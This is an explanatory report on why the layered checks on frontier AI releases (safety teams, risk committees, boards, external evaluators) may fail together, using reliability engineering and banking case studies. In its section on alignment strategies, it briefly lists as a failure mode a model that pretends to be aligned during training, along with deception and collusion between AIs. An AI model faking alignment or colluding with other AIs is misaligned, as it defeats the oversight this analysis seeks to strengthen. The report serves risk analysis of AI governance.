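# Correlated failure of safety teams, boards and external evaluators at frontier AI labs

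## The checks on a frontier lab and what each is meant to catch

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models might do great harm, such as by helping a novice make a biological weapon, so the labs have set up several checks on a finished model before its public release. An internal safety team tests the model. A risk committee, or an officer with a similar job, reads the results and advises on release. A board of directors oversees the executives. External evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research or a government AI institute, run their own tests on some models.

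Four checks stand between a dangerous model and its release. If one misses a problem, the next should catch it, unless they all fail for the same reason. That could happen because all four work towards the same release date and get much of their information from the company they are checking.

Labs publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. The details differ between companies, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several recurring features, including conditions for halting development and some form of both internal and external oversight.

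### From late training to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and one with Critical capability would open a new route to severe harm.

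As the first check, safety staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. In biology, for example, they check whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures or order precursor materials online. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold, and it treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could come about, the measures meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

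The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree on the arrangement itself, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for a subject such as biology or cyber. OpenAI says they all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

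Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several parts of the company. The group can recommend release if it concludes that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. It can also ask for more evidence, such as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or a more limited release.

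The group cannot stop anything. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the chief executive. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company's structure. The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) went further and said the SSC itself can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But under the framework a launch does not have to wait for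 the committee's approval, so the model is released unless the directors intervene. To intervene, they have to know there is a problem, and under the framework they get their reports from the leadership whose decision they are reviewing.

The external evaluator may receive nothing. OpenAI commits to bringing in third parties only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, says only that the company "may" ask for outside input. When a lab does invite outsiders, their access can be extensive. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which companies describe their own practices, OpenAI reports that more than 100 external red-teamers worked with successive snapshots of GPT-4o, its 2024 model,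 for several months before launch. Such evidence is still only one input to the advisory group, like the evidence from every other source.

This procedure is changing. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to be rated Critical, for cyber capability. A Critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as before release, so for such a model the procedure starts during training. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage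 in which a model learns from rewards.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and some internal ones. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. Colleagues criticise the draft Risk Report. Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, which has no share in the decision, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decides with the chief executive whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for release.

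Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve a Risk Report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

Outside review at Anthropic also consists mostly of reading. The reviewer receives the Risk Report with almost nothing redacted, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company must arrange a full review if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The weak point is that the review can easily finish after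 the model is already in use. The report goes to the board and the Trust only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and the reviewer receives it within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

Set side by side, the four layers have very unequal powers:

| Layer | Task | Reports to | Who pays | Power over a release |
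|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Tests capabilities and safeguards, writes up the results | Head of safety, within management | The lab | Advice only |
| Risk committee or officer | Judges whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough | At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate | The lab | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: advice only. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer: shares the decision with the chief executive |
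| Board or its safety committee | Oversees the executives | The SSC answers to the OpenAI Foundation's board; a board answers to the organisation's stakeholders | Normally the organisation whose board it is | OpenAI: can delay or reverse. Anthropic: approval needed only in marginal-risk cases, though a board can also replace the chief executive |
| External evaluator | Tests the model or reviews the lab's reasoning | Its own management; findings go to the lab | Varies: the lab, donors or, for a government institute, the state | Advice only, plus whatever it is free to publish |

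Most people on this path advise the executives, who make the decision. The board can overrule the executives if it finds out in time and chooses to.

### The three lines model

Companies in other industries have an established way of dividing up this kind of work, called the three lines model. In the versions published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, operating staff are responsible for risks, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal audit checks both on behalf of the board. The model probably dates from around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Bank regulators recommend it, and 75% of internal audit professionals in a 2015 survey said their organisation followed it.

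In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes how the model would work inside an AI company. The operating staff would be the researchers and product developers. The lead of each research project would be responsible for that project's risks, and responsibility would run up through managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The risk function would consist of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. Its members bring expertise that researchers lack, and they are also supposed to say when the researchers' precautions are inadequate.

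Internal audit would examine how well operating staff and the risk function manage risk. It might look for ways around a safety policy, or hire a red team to find risks that the developers and the risk staff had both missed. Unlike operating staff and the risk function, which are part of management, internal audit is organisationally independent of management and reports directly to the board, usually through the board's audit committee.

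A lab's safety team fits this scheme badly. It trains models to refuse dangerous requests and builds filters around them, which is operating work, but it also judges whether those measures are good enough, which is the risk function's job. Schuett observed that technical safety and governance teams could take on the duties of a risk function but rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advised companies against assigning those duties to them. A later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), adds that the people who develop a model often also run its evaluations and have strong reasons to want it released, though a separate team may repeat the testing before deployment.

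OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks more like a proper risk function, since its job is to question other people's evidence, but it is still part of management. The safety team and the advisory group are two of the four checks, and both answer to the chief executive whose decision they are meant to inform.

The board sits above the three lines. It delegates work to management, receives reports from management and internal audit, and can dismiss the chief executive. External evaluators are outside the company and belong to the model's category of "external assurance providers", which also includes financial auditors and supervisory authorities. Schuett considers them more independent than internal audit but not a replacement for it. An outsider may lack context, the company may withhold sensitive research, and an external audit usually assesses the company at a single point in time.

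He argues for having both because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running, and a head of internal audit tells it how far to believe the chief risk officer. Without the second report, directors have to take the first largely on trust. The model has critics, who mostly cite what happened in banks, but it makes a gap like this one easy to spot.

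### Which labs have internal audit

Schuett noted in 2022, from published company documents, that Alphabet and Microsoft have internal audit functions. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so it has an auditor at least at its parent company. But Schuett thought that such teams at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. In a later paper, he found no public sign that the frontier labs themselves had set up internal audit, though he cautioned that they might have structures they had not made public.

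Outside checks on the labs had not obviously improved by the end of 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes outside evaluations of particular capabilities, by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, along with standard security certificates. It reports little evidence that anyone was checking a lab's governance as a whole, or whether the lab kept to its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it does not specify who does the assessing.

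Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names an internal audit function in its latest governance document. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 mentions a chief compliance officer, a general counsel and a yearly assessment of the framework. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits the company to regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party check on whether it followed its main procedures. The third-party check covers part of an internal auditor's job, but Anthropic limits it to procedure and excludes the quality of the outcomes. Either company could employ internal auditors without mentioning them in a safety policy. On this evidence, Google DeepMind has internal audit through Alphabet, but it is unknown whether OpenAI and Anthropic have it.

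### Weak layers and layers that fail together

Internal audit, a nonprofit board and an outside evaluator are all attempts at organisational independence, meaning separate reporting lines, funding and powers. This independence is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee that the layers will make different mistakes. On OpenAI's path, the advisory group reads the testers' reports, the chief executive reads the group's reports, and the directors read what the executives send them. If the original tests miss a dangerous capability, everyone further up can do careful work and miss it too. This is a cascade, in which one layer fails because another layer it depends on has failed. Layers can also fail together without depending on each other, through a common cause such as a release deadline that leaves all of them short of time.

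Correlated failure means that several layers fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict if they were independent. A weak layer is a different problem, because it misses a lot whatever the others do, and better tests or more staff may fix it. If a safety team and an external evaluator each miss one dangerous model in ten, for unrelated reasons, the evaluator will catch most of what the team lets through. But if they both miss the same one in ten, because the same deadline cut both sets of tests short, the evaluator will catch nothing that the team missed, even though their individual miss rates haven't changed.

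## The arithmetic of checks that share a cause

Suppose a lab has three checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. So several mediocre checks can catch more dangerous models than one very good check. But this calculation holds only if a miss by one check doesn't make the others more likely to miss the same model.

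For two layers, A and B, a slightly longer formula covers correlated misses as well. Write pA and pB for the two miss rates:

P(A and B) = pA pB + r √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

If two layers have miss rates pA and pB, the probability that both miss is pA pB + r√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB)). The first term is the probability under independence. The correlation, r, measures how far the two layers tend to miss the same models. It is 0 if their misses are independent, and 1 if they have equal miss rates and always miss the same models. With both miss rates at 0.1, the square root is 0.09, so an r of 0.3 adds 0.027 to the original 0.01 and raises joint failure from 1% to 3.7%. Auditing the layers one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each miss rate would still be 0.1.

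This arithmetic overstates how well the labs' checks work, because it counts a dangerous model as stopped once any layer notices the danger, when most layers can only advise.

### Calm releases and pressured releases

A release deadline can correlate the misses of layers that never communicate. Suppose 80% of a lab's releases happen in calm periods, when each of three layers misses 5% of dangers. The other 20% happen under pressure, with less time for testing, and each layer misses 50%. Dangerous models are equally common in both kinds of release, and within each kind the layers' misses are independent. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured the real ones.

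Over all releases, each layer misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% of dangers. An analyst who knew only that figure and assumed independence would cube it and get 0.27%, about one dangerous model in 360. The true figure is 2.5%, or one in 40:

| Period | Share of releases | Each layer misses | All three miss | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.01% |
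| Under pressure | 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| All releases | 100% | 14% | 2.51% | 2.51% |

Nearly all the joint failures come from the fifth of releases made under pressure. A lab that measured its layers only in quiet months would underestimate the risk even more than the analyst did. It would find a miss rate of 5% for each layer, cube it, and expect one joint failure in 8,000 releases.

The correlation between any two of these layers is only about 0.27, but it makes the later layers less effective, because a miss by the first means the release is probably a pressured one. The second layer misses 14% of all dangers but 37% of those the first missed, and the third misses 48% of those the first two missed.

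A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce joint failure from 2.5% to 1.25%. If the layers failed independently, it would cut the rate sevenfold, but in a pressured release it has a 50% chance of missing the problem, like the other three. Making every layer more careful in calm periods would barely reduce joint failure. Halving each layer's miss rate under pressure, from 50% to 25%, would reduce it to about 0.3% without adding a layer.

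The lab could also replace one of the three layers with one that misses 14% of dangers regardless of the deadline. The layers' average miss rate would stay the same, but the chance that all three miss a danger would drop to 0.7%. Even a replacement that missed 30% of dangers regardless of the deadline would reduce that chance, to 1.6%. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 48%.

### The beta factor

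Engineers encountered this problem with pumps, valves and sensors long before there were AI models to check. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes that disable several components at once. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of textbook slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits the nuclear industry with leading the work on methods for handling such failures and traces the first guidance to a 1975 reactor safety study.

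The simplest of these methods splits a component's failures in two. A share β comes from the common cause, and the remaining share, 1 − β, is random and independent. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, engineers assume that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. For n layers with miss rate p, joint failure is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three layers each miss 10% of problems, and β, the share of those misses due to a common cause, is 10%, then all three miss the same problem 1.07% of the time. The common cause contributes 1% and independent failures contribute 0.07%. The total is more than ten times the 0.1% expected if the layers were fully independent. A fourth layer would lower it only to 1.01%, and adding more could not bring it below 1%.

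The beta-factor model describes a worse case than the deadline example, in which each layer still had an even chance of catching the danger. It suits a cause that makes every layer miss the danger, such as a dangerous capability that no existing test can bring out. A deadline only lowers each layer's chance of catching the danger, so extra layers still help a little.

Engineers usually get β from records of equipment failures in service, but software has few such records. Partly for that reason, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method for digital control systems. It also distinguishes the shared cause from the coupling mechanism, the feature that exposes several components to that cause. At a lab, the cause might be a rival's launch, and the coupling mechanism might be a single testing window, the time between a model being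 ready for safety testing and the decision to release it.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Even without a deadline or accident, layers can fail together because some problems are harder than others. The theory comes from N-version programming, a 1970s scheme in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that the programs would fail independently.

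Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that they generally would not. For each input, they considered the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write which would fail on it. This proportion is the input's difficulty. If two teams work in complete isolation, then on any one input their programs do fail independently. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, and for an input picked at random the chance that both fail is

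(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The square is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so on average, programs from isolated teams fail together at least as often as independent programs would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

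The deadline example has the same structure, with kinds of release in place of inputs. For two layers, the square of the average miss rate is 0.14² = 0.0196, and the variance in the miss rate between calm and pressured releases is 0.0324. Their sum is 0.052, so both layers miss the same danger 5.2% of the time.

When difficulty varies a lot between inputs, that variance can account for most joint failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example in which 99% of inputs are easy for every program and the rest range from slightly to very hard. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.00336% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. The second program succeeds in only about a third of the cases where the first one fails.

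Adding programs helps, but far less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee needed 17 programs to match the reliability of five independent ones. If more than half of all programs would get a given input wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to get it wrong.

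This means that a lab cannot make its checks fully independent through contracts or reporting lines. A safety team and an external evaluator with different employers and no contact would still tend to miss the same capability if it was hard for anyone to test.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from the same specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment,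 each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

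Programs from different universities shared failures, so a common teacher can't explain them. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. One was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

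Knight and Leveson had tested only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and were careful not to conclude that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, groups of three programs voting by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. Other controlled experiments gave similar results. Redundancy still brought a large benefit, though much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

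The students could choose their own methods, and many evidently chose similar ones. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, worked out what happens if the teams have to use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and a covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for method A are also hard for method B. If A is strong where B is weak, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

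That is possible in theory, but *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper in the same line of work, considers it unlikely in practice. However, it also notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even without a negative covariance. An external evaluator that repeats a lab's own tests is therefore the least useful kind. Interest in the subject has recently revived because AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

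### Common cause and cascade

Deadlines and hard problems are common causes, meaning that each can make several checks fail. In a cascade, one check fails because another did, so the probability of joint failure has to be calculated differently. For example, a board that hears only what the safety team reports cannot catch what the team misses.

Suppose the safety team misses 10% of dangers and the board fails to act on 10% of the dangers it learns about. If the board has its own source of information, and either body can stop a release, only 1% of dangers get past both. If instead the team can only report, and the board knows only what the team reports, a danger gets through when either of them fails. The team misses 10%, and the board lets through a tenth of the remaining 90%, which makes 19% in all. Adding a committee between them that fails to pass on 10% of what it reads raises the figure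 to 27%. Engineers call the first arrangement parallel and the others series, but they can look the same on an organisation chart.

The remedies differ too. More time helps layers that share a deadline, but it doesn't help a board whose only informant has missed the problem. Internal audit would give the directors a second informant, but the auditors would still share a common cause of failure with the other layers if they had to finish by the same release date. Both problems can occur in one episode, as when a deadline cuts the safety team's tests short and the incomplete results then mislead everyone who reads them.

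### When extra guards make each guard worse

All of these calculations assume that a layer's miss rate stays the same no matter who else is checking. That is true of programs, but people can check differently when they know others are checking too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards on nuclear sites, and the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could reduce security.

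Sagan had three mechanisms in mind. The first is that an added component can bring down the whole system, as when an extra guard is working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, retells Sagan's comparison with aircraft, in which a spare engine covers for one that stops but could also catch fire and destroy the plane. The second is social shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected take more risks.

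Whether shirking makes extra guards counterproductive depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces the effectiveness of the others. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each addition lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough, the force peaks at 84% effectiveness with two guards and is worthless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard leaves the others with 85% of their previous effectiveness. The peak then rises to about 92%, with five guards, and effectiveness declines slowly after that. If each guard keeps 95%, the force gets close to perfect and stays there. Bunn found no public data on which curve is right, and he points out that Sagan offered a warning and did not recommend against hiring guards.

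Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supports the worry about insiders. In it, shirking makes the problem worse, but overcompensation alone does not make the system backfire. Because he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are consistent with one another but not how real guards behave.

A lab's safety team might test a model less thoroughly because an external evaluator will check it later, while the evaluator assumes the team has covered the basics. Both then miss more problems, and a calculation that uses their old miss rates will underestimate the chance that both miss the same problem, even if it has the correlation right. But people may also be more willing to act when they aren't alone. Bunn reports that some nuclear guards expected to run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outnumbered, and thought a larger force might stand and fight. A safety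 researcher may likewise find it easier to object to a release if an outside evaluator has already objected. It is unknown which effect is stronger at the labs.

Bunn points out that security staff face intelligent opponents who look for whatever the designers overlooked, which complicates every formula above. Eckhardt and Lee's averages assume that inputs arrive by chance, but someone trying to misuse a model will search for a request that every safeguard handles badly. One such request may be enough, however rare it would be in ordinary use.

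### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

AI researchers have begun to ask the same questions about alignment techniques, the methods for getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

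They then took seven real techniques and seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique might well fail, and judged from the literature which conditions threaten which technique. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into present training methods. Developers can train a model on human ratings of its answers, train it on another AI's ratings, or use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

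- a very large or sudden jump in capability
- a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned
- tasks on which judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it
- narrow training that unexpectedly makes a model misbehave more broadly
- good behaviour in training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

The two techniques that avoid most of these conditions, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are expensive. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Iterated amplification has people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results. Both can fail because the developer is unwilling to pay for them, a failure mode that the cheap techniques avoid. Dung and Mai expect private labs to refuse for fear of falling behind.

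The authors call their analysis exploratory, and parts of it are unsettled. For example, in their summary table iterated amplification is free of the risks from deception and from collusion between AIs, but in their text they say it may be prone to both. Their judgements are mostly yes or no, so they don't give a value for r, because two techniques can share a failure mode that rarely occurs.

Dung and Mai deliberately left out evaluations and governance, so none of the overlaps they found applies to a board or an external evaluator. People can also fail for reasons a training method can't, such as fear for their jobs or owning shares in the company. But listing the conditions under which each layer would fail and seeing which recur, as Dung and Mai do, still works for boards and evaluators. So does giving extra credit to a layer that fails for different reasons, even if it fails more often.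 The calm and pressured releases led to the same advice. Among the failure conditions, unwillingness to accept a slower or weaker product for safety carries over most directly, since it is already about companies. A lab with that attitude may also decline to give its safety team more time or to act on an evaluator's bad news.

### Why nobody can yet estimate the correlation at labs

Knight and Leveson could measure dependence because they had 27 programs, a million tests and a reference program that supplied the right answers. A lab normally has one board and one central safety organisation, releases a handful of major models a year, and has no equivalent of the reference program. A model that passes every check and causes no trouble may still have been dangerous.

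Labs cannot come close to running enough trials to establish how often all their checks fail together. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident of a failure rate no worse than one in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 trials in a row without a failure. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous models would jointly fail at that rate. To confirm it, the labs would have to build about 4,600 dangerous models and catch every one. Strong correlation could also stay hidden for years. In the deadline example, a lab could produce 40 dangerous models and still have a 36% chance of seeing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions of life-critical software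 fail independently, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace one.

The few episodes on record are also a biased sample, which can make independent layers look correlated. Imagine 1,000 dangerous models and two layers that each miss 10%, independently. Both layers catch 810 of the models, exactly one layer misses 180, and both miss 10. Suppose outsiders hear about all ten joint failures, one in ten of the single misses, and none of the successes. They then know of 28 cases. Layer A failed in 19 of them, and layer B also failed in 10 of those 19, so B seems to fail more than half the time when A does. Across all 1,000 models, the true proportion is 10%.

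A count of known joint failures can also be too low, because when every layer misses a danger and nobody exploits it, the failure leaves no trace. To correct for bias in either direction, researchers would need records of the releases that a check delayed or changed, and the labs don't publish these systematically.

When inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find a deficiency in one component, they raise their estimate of that component's chance of failure. They also raise their estimate of the chance that a common cause will disable the redundant components alongside it, because whatever went wrong with the first may have affected them all.

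## What banking, aviation and auditing show about checks that fail together

Banks and aircraft makers have relied on layers of checks for much longer than frontier labs have. When those layers failed, official inquiries used internal records and interviews to find out what the people responsible for each layer had known. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat ran an experiment on the auditors who check factories for pollution.

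### The trouble with "defence"

The three lines model, usually called "three lines of defence" until 2020, was widely adopted by banks. After the financial crisis, the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined banks' conduct and concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the model seemed to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The report found that the model had blurred responsibilities, and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the revenue. Shared responsibility also let executives argue that nobody in particular was to blame for a decision everyone had been party to, which the Commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express defence".

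A shared aim can be a common cause of failure in a bank, weakening all three lines of defence at once. The bank's own staff make bad loans because the bank wants to grow, and the risk managers and auditors work for the same bank. The word "defence" suggests a castle with three walls and an enemy outside, where the defenders are stronger because they all want to keep the enemy out.

*The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) identifies four weaknesses in the model. Banks reward operating staff more for revenue than for control. Risk staff work closely with the people they check and can come to share their views. Risk staff also tend to be less senior and less well paid, so they may lack the expertise to challenge a complicated trade. Internal auditors choose what to examine based on where they think the risks are, and they may be wrong.

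In two of their examples, staff noticed problems but the checks still failed. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk staff inquired several times into irregularities in his trades but accepted his false explanations. At UBS, internal auditors found weaknesses in the controls on the desk that traded derivatives based on US mortgages, but they took months to finish their report, and the delay proved critical.

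Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of external auditors and bank supervisors, who would exchange more information with internal auditors. They warned that poor information flows between these groups could cause new problems. Good information flows can also cause problems if they lead one checker to rely on another. Arndorfer and Minto cite guidance from the US Federal Reserve that encourages its examiners to rely on internal auditors' work while monitoring its quality. Relying on that work saves the examiners time, but it makes them more likely to miss whatever the auditors missed.

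Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, asked whether the three lines model was a robust framework or "just lines in the sand". Schuett quotes their version of a common complaint, that when several people are in charge, no one really is. Howard Davies had chaired the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, until 2003, the year it published what may have been the first document to name the model. Maria Zhivitskaya's earlier thesis, *The practice of risk oversight since the global financial crisis* (2015), drew on 61 interviews and 17 weeks of fieldwork at major financial institutions in London. One problem Schuett takes from it is that risk staff may not realise they see only what operating staff choose to show them.

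In July 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors renamed its scheme the Three Lines Model, dropping the word "defence". The institute wanted the model to cover how risk management helps an organisation achieve its objectives, as well as how it prevents losses. The new name removes the misleading image, but the change doesn't address the Commission's complaint that the people pursuing the bank's objectives already dominated the people checking them.

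*Whose line is it anyway?*, an Oliver Wyman consultancy note by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues, argues that the model's foundations are sound and that banks get poor results because they adopt it half-heartedly. Davies and Zhivitskaya also gave the model some credit, calling it the most carefully articulated system of risk management yet developed. They thought extra lines would only complicate it. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that banks including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander have still revised their versions, with changes such as intermediate layers of control.

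This defence is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. The actual fall may have been smaller than they perceived.

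### HBOS

HBOS, one of the UK's largest banks, had all three lines of defence, a board, an external auditor and a supervisor. It was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax, a mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland. It grew fast, lending heavily against commercial property and borrowing on the financial markets to cover the gap between its loans and its customers' deposits. On 1 October 2008, when it was nearly unable to pay its debts, it asked the Bank of England for emergency funding.

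The Parliamentary Commission published a separate report on the collapse. According to a summary in UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”* (2013), the Commission estimated that the corporate division's loans lost about £25 billion from 2008 to 2011, a fifth of the value of its loan book. The fullest account is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the two regulators that replaced the FSA.

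**The risk function and internal audit.** The heads of HBOS's corporate and international divisions signed off large loans in each other's divisions. Group Risk, the central risk function, sampled loans after approval and checked only whether staff had followed the approval process. Like the shirking guards Sagan warned about, internal audit left it to others to judge the quality of lending decisions, because it believed that Group Risk or the divisions had the expertise. The FCA and PRA said this left a "fundamental gap".

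One witness said that Group Risk also came under pressure to agree a position with the divisions before it went to the non-executive directors. Group Risk did warn the board that the bank's ability to manage credit risk lagged behind the industry's, but that was in July 2008, less than three months before the collapse.

HBOS's directors knew that the bank depended heavily on market funding. The minutes of a board meeting in March 2005 describe it as "structurally illiquid". But they thought of this mainly as a limit on how fast the bank could grow, when it was a threat to its survival. They knew much less about the quality of the loans. Jo Dawson, a board member at the time, recalled that until about early 2008 nearly every report from Group Risk and internal audit described a corporate business that was steadily improving. Few of the directors had the expertise to question these reports.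 Of the twelve non-executives who served between 2005 and the collapse, only one had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007.

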